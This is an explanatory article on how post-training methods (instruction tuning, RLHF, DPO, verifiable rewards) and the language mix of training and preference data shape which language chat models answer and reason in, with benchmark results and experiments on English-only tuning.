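# How Instruction Tuning and RLHF Shape the Languages Chat Models Prefer

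## How chat models are trained, and what a default language is

A chat model is a language model adapted to answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. Developers start with a base model, which can only continue a text, and adapt it through post-training, which means all training after that point. Post-training uses example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. These methods aim at helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but they can also affect whether a question in Korean gets a Korean or an English answer, which language the model writes its reasoning in, and whether its English follows American or Indian usage. Because most post-training material has been in English, the usual concern is that post-training pulls models towards English in one or more of these respects.

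### From base model to chat model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y, consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model to make a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises −log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over all the tokens in the collection, where π is the model, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a policy. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at replying to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a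 base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data. Developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good answer, and wrap each pair in a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's text from the assistant's. They usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions:

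SFT loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the answer's tokens only

The model thus learns to imitate the language of the answers, among other things, and uses the language of the prompts only as context. The amount of data used at this stage varies widely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert puts the figure at about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, with mostly synthetic answers.

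For many requests it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good one. Preference data records such judgements, from human labellers or from another model. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. A reward model then turns the comparisons into a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, then

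P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either judgement, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A higher average score on English prompts than on Swahili prompts is therefore no evidence, taken alone, that a reward model favours English. A fair test has to hold the prompt fixed and vary the language of the answer.

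Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change the chat model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers, and π₀ is a fixed reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Without it, the optimiser can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well.

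This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At its optimum, RLHF reweights the answers that the reference model could already give. If one answer scores β higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

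Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss for training directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

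The loss falls as the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model. Because the loss depends only on this gap, both probabilities can fall. Lambert notes that they often do, with the rejected answer's falling more, and that some probability then moves to answers outside the data.

The newest standard stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name as a last step after instruction tuning and preference tuning. A program replaces the reward model, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running unit tests on code. The objective has the same form as in RLHF, with a simpler reward. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) sets r(x, y) to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise,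 and again uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its reference. Many developers now drop the penalty, because a program is harder to exploit than a reward model and long training runs benefit from letting the model move further from its reference. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, mainly uses β = 0. Models with a lot of this training write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The language of that reasoning doesn't affect the reward unless developers add a separate term for it, as some do.

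InstructGPT was trained in three consecutive steps. Current recipes are longer and differ between laboratories. Lambert describes several from 2026 in which developers train separate specialist models for different domains and then train a single final model to match them. A finished model's outputs show which languages it uses, but not which training stage is responsible. To find that out, researchers need to compare the same model before and after a stage, or run the same training twice with different data.

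### Four meanings of language preference

"Language preference" can refer to the language of the answer, the language of the visible reasoning, the variety used within a language, or better performance in one language than in another. A model can have any one of these preferences without the others. Suppose a user in Lisbon asks, in Portuguese, what three bus tickets cost. One model might reason in Portuguese but reply in English, while another works out the total in English before replying in Portuguese. A third might use Portuguese throughout but write *ônibus*, the Brazilian word for "bus", where the user would say *autocarro*. A fourth might write flawless European Portuguese but get such sums wrong more often than it does in English.

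Measurements also need to keep them separate. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, score reasoning models on three measures: accuracy, the share of reasoning traces in the requested language (thinking-language consistency) and the share of final answers in the requested language (answer-language consistency). On accuracy alone, a model that replies correctly in a language the user cannot read would get full marks. None of the three measures detects the *ônibus* problem, which requires a test of spelling, vocabulary and grammar within a single language.

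### Separating the language from the content

A simple identity helps to say what a training stage has changed. If every answer is in exactly one language, then

P(answer | prompt) = P(language | prompt) × P(answer | language, prompt)

The probability of an answer is the product of two factors. The first is the total probability of all answers in the same language, and the second is the probability of that particular answer among them. A model generates one token at a time rather than choosing a language and then an answer, though the first few tokens often determine the language of the rest. Answers that mix languages need a separate category.

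A model's default language is the one it uses when the prompt doesn't call for a particular language, as with a bare equation, or the one it uses despite what the prompt implies, as when it answers a Korean question in English. Which language a model uses is separate from how well it performs in that language. A model may reliably answer in Korean but give worse answers than it would in another language. The same distinction applies to reasoning traces. Regional variety can be a matter of language choice or of performance, depending on whether one counts, for example, Brazilian and European Portuguese as two languages or one.

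The instruction-tuning loss for one example can be written as −log P(language | prompt) − log P(answer | language, prompt). Training on an example therefore makes its language more likely for its prompt, as well as teaching the content of the answer. An English answer to an English prompt doesn't show the model which language to use for a Korean prompt. That depends on how the model generalises, and English-only tuning can lead it to answer Korean prompts in English too.

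When the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO pair are in the same language, log P(language | prompt) appears in the loss once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the loss compares only content. Training can still change the model's choice of language, because the same parameters produce both the language and content probabilities, and the probability that DPO takes away from both answers has to go to other answers, which may be in other languages. When the two answers are in different languages, the pair directly trains the choice of language.

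For RLHF, the exact solution above implies that a language's share after training is its share in the reference model, multiplied by the average of exp(r / β) over the answers in that language and divided by Z(x). Suppose the reference model replies to a German prompt in German 80% of the time and in English 20% of the time, and every English answer scores higher than every German one by exactly β. At the optimum, English makes up about 40% of the answers. A small bias in the reward model can thus change the language mix substantially if β is small. With verifiable rewards, the same formula raises the share of whichever language the reference model answers correctly in more often. If developers set β to zero, the objective scores all correct answers equally, and the language the model ends up using depends on the course of training.

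### Measuring language confusion

Language confusion is a model's failure to answer in the language the user wants. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from code-switching, the natural alternation between languages in bilingual speech, and describe three levels of it. Given an Arabic prompt, a model may write the whole answer in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert single English words into Arabic lines.

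The Language Confusion Benchmark contains 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. In the 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in one language and implicitly expects a reply in it. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are in English and explicitly request a reply in another language, for example with "Reply in Turkish". The benchmark excludes prompts that call for code, equations or very short answers, because automatic language identification works poorly on them. It therefore leaves out much of the material that dominates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

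Two numbers summarise the results. Let R be the set of all answers, L the set of answers with at least one line in the wrong language, and W the set of answers with at least one stray word. The line-level pass rate is

LPR = |R ∖ L| / |R|

and the word-level pass rate is

WPR = |(R ∖ L) ∖ W| / |R ∖ L|

WPR ignores answers that have already failed the line-level check, since nearly all of them would also fail the word-level check. In an example from Marchisio and colleagues, a model answers one of 100 Arabic prompts in Arabic and the other 99 in English. Its LPR is 1/100, or 1%. Only the Arabic answer counts towards WPR, and it contains no English words, so WPR is 1/1, or 100%. Because WPR alone would make this model look perfect, the benchmark also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR), which here is 2%.

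The detection is approximate. An automatic language identifier, fastText, labels each line of more than four words. For six languages in non-Latin scripts, the word-level test looks for lower-case English dictionary words. For languages in the Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so an English word in a Spanish sentence goes undetected. The benchmark covers standardised languages but not dialects. It also stops each answer after 100 tokens, which favours models whose tokenizers cut text into smaller pieces, because their answers contain less text and so have fewer chances for error.

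Sampling settings affect LPR, so it is not a direct estimate of P(language | prompt) averaged over prompts. Marchisio and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which sharpens the probabilities, and then nucleus sampling at 0.75, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 75%. If a model would begin an answer with an Arabic token 60% of the time and an English one 40% of the time, the temperature changes this to about 79% and 21%. Nucleus sampling then removes the English token, so the answer always begins in Arabic. A mild tendency can therefore show up as a pass rate near 0% or 100%, and a small shift in the underlying probabilities can move a model from one extreme to the other.

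Researchers still use these measures in 2026. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies LPR to prompts with worked examples in a different language, and *AdaMame* (2026) applies both rates to reasoning traces instead of answers. But figures with the same name are not always comparable. An answer fails LPR if a single line is in the wrong language, whereas Shafique and Marchisio's answer-language consistency assigns one language to the whole answer. *TLPO* (2026) uses WPR to mean the share of all generated words written in the target language's script, with no answers left out. If the 100 answers in the Arabic example were equally long, that version of WPR would be 1%, not 100%.

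## Which languages post-training data and its labellers represent

The language mix of post-training data depends on who writes the prompts, who or what writes the answers, who ranks them, and which examples developers discard. A Korean question adds nothing to training if a filter deletes it. If the question is kept but paired with an English answer, it teaches the model to reply to Korean in English. Some of the largest differences in language mix between open data sets come from a single routine step.

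### Who wrote and judged InstructGPT's data

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described in some detail the people who produced InstructGPT's training data. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the instruction-tuning set. OpenAI's customers wrote 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning, by typing them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. For most of the project, customers got access through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks.

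Ouyang and colleagues ran a language-identification program on roughly 110,000 instructions, and it labelled about 96% of them as English. They thought the true share might be 99% or more, because the program makes mistakes. That leaves roughly 1,100 to 4,400 instructions in all other languages. The paper lists 36 of these languages, from Spanish to Tibetan, though some of the rarer ones may be the program's errors. The count covers only instructions, so it doesn't show how many of the French or Korean ones had answers in the same language.

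OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Its screening test measured how well candidates recognised and handled sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings, but did not require any language other than English. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest were from seven other countries. The labellers' nationalities were much more varied than the languages in the data, and neither Bengali nor Tagalog is among the 36 languages on the list. The labellers' own varieties of English may still have influenced the model, but that is a separate question from the choice of language.

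The contractors had instructions to skip any evaluation they lacked the expertise for, but they sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. The labelling instructions printed in the paper include a request for sensitivity to international users, for example by not assuming that "football" means the American game, but no rule about the language of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the finished model often replied in English to instructions in other languages, but they did not measure how often. They were more struck that it could follow such instructions at all, given how few it had seen.

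### How one filter changes an open data set

Outsiders can count the languages in post-training data when it is open. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran language identification on the instruction data of two open chat models, Tülu 2 and Zephyr. Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, was trained on a mixture of existing collections that its developers intended to be English. Zephyr was trained on UltraChat, a large set of conversations generated by ChatGPT.

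| Language | Share of Tülu 2 mix | Share of UltraChat | Samples in Tülu 2 mix | Samples in UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9% | 99.9% | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 0.06% | 33,091 | 876 |
| French | 2.3% | 0.02% | 30,977 | 359 |
| Korean | 1.8% | 0.0003% | 23,293 | 4 |
| Japanese | 1.6% | 0.0006% | 20,926 | 9 |
| German | 0.9% | 0.004% | 12,270 | 65 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.0002% | 3,761 | 3 |

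The small UltraChat shares here differ from the published ones, which are 100 times too small because Ryan and colleagues added a percent sign to fractions without converting them. They made the same mistake with Bengali in the Tülu mix, where 71 examples are about 0.005% of the data, not the published 0.000058%.

About 13.1% of the Tülu mix (some 173,000 samples) is not in English. Ryan and colleagues traced 141,970 of these to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users. Another 16,801 came from FLAN, a set of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, and 11,441 came from Open Assistant, a volunteer project. ShareGPT's users wrote in whatever language they liked, and most of their non-English text stayed in the mix.

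A language filter runs a classifier over each conversation and keeps only those the classifier is confident are in English. Removing all of ShareGPT's non-English samples would have cut the non-English share of Tülu's mix from 13.1% to about 2.6%. Removing those in FLAN and Open Assistant as well would have cut it to about 0.2%, close to UltraChat's 0.1%. Ryan and colleagues infer from the counts that UltraChat went through a stricter filter, though its conversations are also machine-generated, so there may have been less to remove. They link the accidental non-English samples in Tülu's mix to the model's better question answering in several languages.

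More recent open mixes are not necessarily more varied. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of post-training data sets, reports that 99.3% of SmolTalk is in English and that a later Tülu mix is also overwhelmingly English. The Tülu mix's content also differs by language. Mathematics makes up 42% of its English samples and coding about 17%, while its Russian and Chinese samples are mostly requests for information. A model trained on such data gets less practice in Russian and Chinese than in English, and very little of that practice is in mathematics or code.

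Some filters target one language. The Allen Institute for AI meant its reasoning model Olmo 3 Think to work in English, so it deleted every post-training answer in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), this removed 3.86% of the examples from Open Assistant and about 1.1% of those from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. The published figure for Aya, a multilingual set, is 5.62%, but the sizes before and after filtering (98,863 and 98,598) imply a total loss of only 0.3%, so the figures cannot all be right. Because the filter tests for Chinese characters, it does not remove Spanish or Finnish answers. It probably removes many Japanese ones, since written Japanese uses Chinese characters.

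The languages in human-written post-training data reflect who contributed. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the second Open Assistant release has 61,278 examples in English, 26,811 in Spanish, 76 in Arabic and none in Telugu, a language of southern India. The human-written part of Aya has 8,439 examples in Telugu, more than twice as many as in English, and only 241 in German. The larger Aya collection, which adds templated and machine-translated material, has about 4.1 million Telugu examples, about 480 times as many as the human-written part.

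### Who ranks the answers

Preference data has been even more heavily English than instruction data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) compares eight earlier general-purpose preference sets, released between 2022 and 2024, and only Open Assistant includes languages other than English. Tülu 2 and Zephyr both used UltraFeedback, an English-only set, for preference tuning, although Tülu 2's instruction data was 13% non-English.

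HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, contains 40,476 samples. Of these, 8,063 (19.9%) form the multilingual subset, which covers 13 natural languages. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of the subset, Korean for 10.4%, and French and Spanish for 10.1% each. Indonesian has the smallest share, at 2.1%, or about 170 samples. The subset contains no Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Wang and colleagues took the multilingual prompts from ShareGPT and the language proportions follow that source, so the mix reflects which ChatGPT users had shared their conversations by April 2023.

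More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated the data. Scale AI recruited annotators for the general, science and coding subsets. Translated, a translation company, recruited those for the multilingual subset, who had to be fluent in the language they judged. About 85% of the annotators for the general subset were in the United States, Britain or Canada. In the multilingual subset, the largest groups were in China (12.9%), South Korea (7.1%) and Taiwan (6.0%). Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words of English. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the sample if those three were still far apart.

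Under the guidelines, annotators were to weigh helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity. Answers were normally supposed to be in the language of the prompt. Annotators were to assume that the user was fluent in English, and the penalty for a wrong language depended on how much it inconvenienced that user. For a Chinese prompt, an English answer lost 2 points on a five-point scale and a Japanese answer lost 4.

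Three answers that are perfect apart from their language would thus score 5 in Chinese, 3 in English and 1 in Japanese. The English answer would also beat a Chinese answer whose mistakes brought it down to 2. Labels that follow this rule favour the user's language first and English second.

Annotators outside the multilingual subset skipped tasks that required fluency in another language, and those within it skipped tasks that required coding. The set therefore has no coding prompts in Korean or French, a gap that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Judgements in the multilingual subset also clustered around "slightly better", while those in the other subsets clustered around "better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the different vendor or the easier prompts may explain the difference.

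### What translated and machine-generated data bring with them

Hiring fluent writers for every language is expensive, so developers often translate English examples or have models write new ones. The instruction-tuning data for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 included 5.0 million multilingual samples translated from English post-training data. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the translating models invented content and performed worse on long inputs, so the team added quality checks.

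The June 2026 model Nemotron 3 Ultra used the same idea with a different procedure. Earlier Nemotron data was translated line by line, which caused quality problems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that the team instead had DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, translate each whole example in one pass. They translated mathematics, code and science examples this way into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, and reused older translations for other languages. In a test on Japanese, the new data improved scores on a multilingual knowledge benchmark.

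For safety training, the team translated 45,000 English examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. They then translated each result back into English and discarded the example if its similarity to the original scored below 0.8, which removed 10–15% per language. After sampling, they had about 15,000 examples in each of the six languages, alongside the 45,000 in English. This check catches lost or garbled meaning but is less likely to catch stilted wording, since a word-for-word translation that no native speaker would write can still translate back into English very well.

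Even a perfectly translated dataset still covers what English-speaking users asked about. A question about American tax returns is still about American tax returns in Hindi. Translating the answers also carries over English ways of organising and phrasing a reply. Developers can avoid the second problem, but not the first, by translating only the prompts and generating new answers.

In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) present a collection of 502,818 examples in English, Italian, French, Spanish and German, about 31% of them in English. For a summarisation set, they translated the source documents and had a model write new summaries in the target language. For conversation, safety and instructions with explicit constraints, they generated examples from scratch because they considered translation inadequate.

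Generating data from scratch still leaves traces of English. To make everyday conversations in four languages, Baiamonte and colleagues adapted a procedure that starts from an English database of common-sense social situations. They replaced the American names with local ones but kept the situations. Quality can also vary by language within a single procedure. Their annotators approved 89% of the English examples in the constrained-instruction set but 72% of the Italian ones. The faults were mostly broken constraints and incomplete instructions.

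Licensing adds another dependence on a few models. Baiamonte and colleagues considered 59 existing data sets and rejected 45 because of their licences or because proprietary models had written part of the content. Any habits of those models, including which language they answer in, pass into the data. One response to this, the Chinese-character filter for Olmo 3, removed 1.17% of a set of instruction-following examples for which QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had written the answers. The English portion is mostly American. In the 21 public post-training sets examined in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), American forms make up 65% to 90% of the words and spellings that differ between American and British English.

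Developers can also start from the answer. For Marco-MoE, an open multilingual model, the developers took descriptive texts on cultural topics and had a model generate an instruction that each text would answer. This gives more control over the subject matter, but the instructions are still model-generated and may not match what people would ask. *Marco-MoE* (2026) also describes taking answers to science questions from Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

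Much multilingual post-training data consists of translation exercises. Marco-MoE's data includes up to 10,000 sentence pairs per language from a web-mined collection, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's also includes parallel sentences. These exercises specify the language of the answer, so they teach a model to follow an explicit request for Turkish but give it little practice in replying in Turkish just because the user wrote in Turkish. Turkish-to-English exercises even pair Turkish text in the prompt with an English answer.

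Models now do much of the labelling too. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback and Nectar, another English-only set. For part of Olmo 3's preference data, the developers collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of open and commercial models, had GPT-4.1 rate them, and used the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. They took two of the four from weaker models so that the pairs would show a clear difference. Machine labels contain the judge's errors. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 is right only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a mostly English test of such judgements, and tends to prefer its own answers. Its instructions partly determine whether it also penalises an answer in the wrong language, as they do for human labellers.

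### What current developers disclose

Developers differ in how much they publish about their language mix. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, is among the more specific. The system's basic instruction set has about 600,000 examples in ten languages. English makes up 53%, and another 18% mixes languages, mostly English with code, which leaves 29% for the other nine. The developers added translation data to cover more languages, so the system covers many more languages in translation than in general conversation.

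NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra describes the translation procedure in detail but gives no total for the multilingual data and no breakdown by language, apart from the safety set. The chat examples began with prompts from users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, and WildChat. GLM-5, a Chinese open model, generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected among them. Users of the two sites were therefore the people whose language most directly shaped these examples, but the report doesn't list their languages either.

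Some developers have released post-training data for languages that the large collections neglect. The release of *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss open model, includes post-training sets for Romansh, which is spoken in eastern Switzerland, and instruction and preference data for African languages. Other developers still use only English in their own post-training. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small model built this way from Gemma 4, Google's multilingual chat model. Its developers then tested how much of the new model's ability in other languages had survived.

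Outsiders know least about the data behind commercial chat models. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 Chat in 2023 but neither its instruction data nor its preference data, and Ryan and colleagues could only guess from the model's stated focus on English that the data was as heavily filtered as UltraChat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the post-training data of their flagship models, so outsiders can't repeat the counts made for Tülu. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists for annotation, either directly or through vendors. Outsiders can't tell from this how many annotators work in each language, or what they are told to do when a Korean question gets an English answer.

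## How English instruction data makes English the default answer

When every prompt and answer in a training set is in English, a model can fit the data either by always answering in English or by answering in the language of the prompt. Both rules produce the same answers and therefore the same loss, so the data don't favour either. Researchers have tested several base models trained on such data with prompts in other languages, and the results range from nearly every answer being in the right language to nearly every answer being in English.

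### The shift towards English during training

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Respond in my Language*, followed a single model through English-only instruction tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions with machine-written answers. They trained it for five epochs, or passes through the data, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

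For the test, Zhang and colleagues took the 80 English instructions of the Vicuna benchmark, dropped ten on coding and mathematics, where language detection is unreliable, and machine-translated the other 70 into ten languages. A program then identified the language of each answer, and they report the share of answers in the language of the prompt. This measure resembles LPR, except that each answer gets a single language label.

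This share kept falling during training in all five languages plotted: French, Spanish, German, Swedish and Chinese. After five epochs, it averaged 54.0% across all ten languages. French had the highest share, at 75.7%, and Chinese the lowest, at 35.7%, with Arabic and Swedish both at 37.1%. A single answer is worth 1.4 points in each language's percentage, so small differences between languages mean little.

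A lower learning rate, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, weakened the effect but did not remove it. Halving the rate raised the average to 65.9%, and cutting the rate to a tenth raised the average to 69.9%. But the larger cut also lowered accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from about 37% to 32%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the average log-probability per token of a French answer to a French prompt with that of the same answer in English. At first the French answer had the higher value, but the English answer's value kept rising during training and eventually overtook it. German and Swedish followed the same pattern, and the average gap over all ten languages also reversed.

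The point where the curves cross has no special meaning, because per-token averages depend on how the tokenizer splits each language. Suppose an English answer takes 100 tokens and its German equivalent takes 150, and both average −1.2 per token. The log-probabilities of the whole answers are then −120 and −180, so the English answer is already far more probable.

The answers in this comparison also come from Alpaca, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention keeping any of them out of training. Part of the rise may therefore have occurred because the model learned these particular English answers, which would be a change in content, not in the choice of language. The falling share of matching answers avoids this problem because it is measured on the model's own replies to other prompts. Together, the two measurements make a good case that English tuning changed this model's choice of language.

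### A Bayesian explanation and its gap

To explain the shift, Zhang and colleagues turn to Bayes' rule. If x is an English prompt and y its English answer, then

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

Training raises the left-hand side. They argue that this may also raise P(y), the prior probability of the English answer regardless of the prompt. A higher prior would make English answers more likely for prompts in other languages too.

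Bayes' rule does not guarantee either step. P(y | x) can rise because P(x | y) rises, with no change in P(y). More importantly, instruction tuning trains only P(y | x). The prior P(y) is the average of P(y | x) over all prompts, so English prompts alone can raise it.

Suppose half of all prompts are in English and half in German, and a model answers 90% of the English prompts and 10% of the German ones in English. English then makes up 50% of its answers. If tuning raises the 90% to 100% and leaves the 10% unchanged, English makes up 55% of all answers. The prior for English has risen, but users writing in German notice no difference. In Bayes' rule for the German prompts, the probability that an English answer belongs to a German prompt falls from 10% to about 9.1%, which exactly cancels the higher prior.

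The argument must therefore also assume that what the model learns about English prompts carries over to German ones. This is plausible because the same weights produce the answers to both, and English-only data contain no example on which this carryover would raise the loss. But only measurement can establish how a neural network generalises. The falling share of matching answers shows the carryover in Llama 2 7B, but other base models behave differently.

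Zhang and colleagues also plotted the vector that the model's last layer produces at the final token of each test prompt, using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the base model, the prompts formed clearly separate groups by language. The groups were less distinct after English tuning and in Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own chat version. This fits the idea that the tuned model makes less use of the prompt's language, but t-SNE distorts distances, and the plot cannot establish a cause.

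### Chat models compared with their base models

Marchisio and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models, using prompts for which the user expects a reply in the same language. Two of the chat models are Llama models from Meta, and two are Command models from Cohere, where the researchers worked. The table gives the average LPR for six languages (Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese) and for all 15 languages in the benchmark, including English.

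| Model | Base, six languages | Chat, six languages | Base, all 15 | Chat, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 | 97.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 | 94.8 | 46.0 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 99.2 |

Post-training moved the two families in opposite directions. Llama 2's chat version passed on 0.3% of the Arabic prompts and none of the Korean ones, where its base model had scored close to 100%. The Spanish score fell only slightly, from 98.0 to 95.7. The six languages in the first two columns are among the most affected, so they show worse results than the full set.

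A base model can get a high LPR just by continuing the text in the same language, because LPR doesn't measure whether the response answers the question. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R's base model often translated a non-English instruction instead of following it. A translation into English counts as a failure, which may explain part of the gap between the Command and Llama base models.

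The comparison also covers all of post-training, including preference tuning. Meta's data are not public, so Marchisio and colleagues infer from the scores that Llama's instruction tuning was centred on English. To test this, they needed to train a model themselves.

### One base model with two sets of instruction data

In one experiment, researchers tuned the 35-billion-parameter base model of Command R twice, once on publicly available English instruction data and once on the same data with multilingual examples added. English still made up 90% of the second mix, and most of the rest came from two machine-translated collections.

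| Language of prompt | Base model | After English tuning | After tuning on 90% English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 94.9 | 54.1 | 99.7 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 59.6 | 100.0 |
| Turkish | 92.0 | 64.0 | 96.8 |
| Korean | 94.2 | 66.7 | 98.0 |
| Japanese | 93.9 | 67.7 | 98.0 |
| Russian | 94.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 68.1 | 82.0 | 97.0 |
| Indonesian | 72.2 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Italian | 74.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
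| Average of all 15 | 86.2 | 77.8 | 98.3 |

Both runs began from the same model, so the difference between 77.8 and 98.3 can be attributed to the data. This is the clearest evidence that English-only instruction data causes answers in the wrong language and that including a modest share of multilingual data prevents them.

The fall from 86.2 to 77.8 is harder to interpret because it averages large changes in both directions. LPR fell in eight languages and rose in seven. English tuning probably taught the model to answer prompts instead of translating them or going off topic, which helped in languages such as Italian, where the base model had often failed. It probably also made English answers more likely, which lowered LPR most where the base model had been nearly perfect, as in Arabic. If so, the average drop of 8.4 points understates how much the tuning increased the model's tendency to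 answer in English.

Tuning on English data can make a model worse at inferring from the prompt which language to use, but much better at following explicit requests for a language. When an English prompt included a request for another language, such as "Reply in Turkish", the base model complied 1.1% of the time. This rose to 78.3% after English-only tuning and to 78.2% after tuning on the multilingual mix. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that complying depends on the ability to follow English instructions, which English data can teach.

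The multilingual examples corrected the model's choice of answer language but did not get rid of occasional stray English words within answers. WPR was 98.7 for the base model, 96.2 after English tuning and 95.5 after multilingual tuning.

### How little other-language data is enough

A small amount of data in one other language can be enough to make a model answer mostly in the prompt's language. Zhang and colleagues repeated their Alpaca experiment with half the examples in English and half in Chinese, keeping the total amount of training the same. The share of answers in the prompt's language rose from 54.0% to 98.4%. The nine test languages, out of ten, that had no examples in the training data also averaged 98.4%. Swedish, Korean and Spanish each reached 100%.

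The Chinese examples rule out always answering in English, but the mixed data still perfectly fits a rule of answering Chinese prompts in Chinese and all others in English. The model instead learned something much closer to matching the language of the prompt, and applied it to Swedish without having seen a Swedish example.

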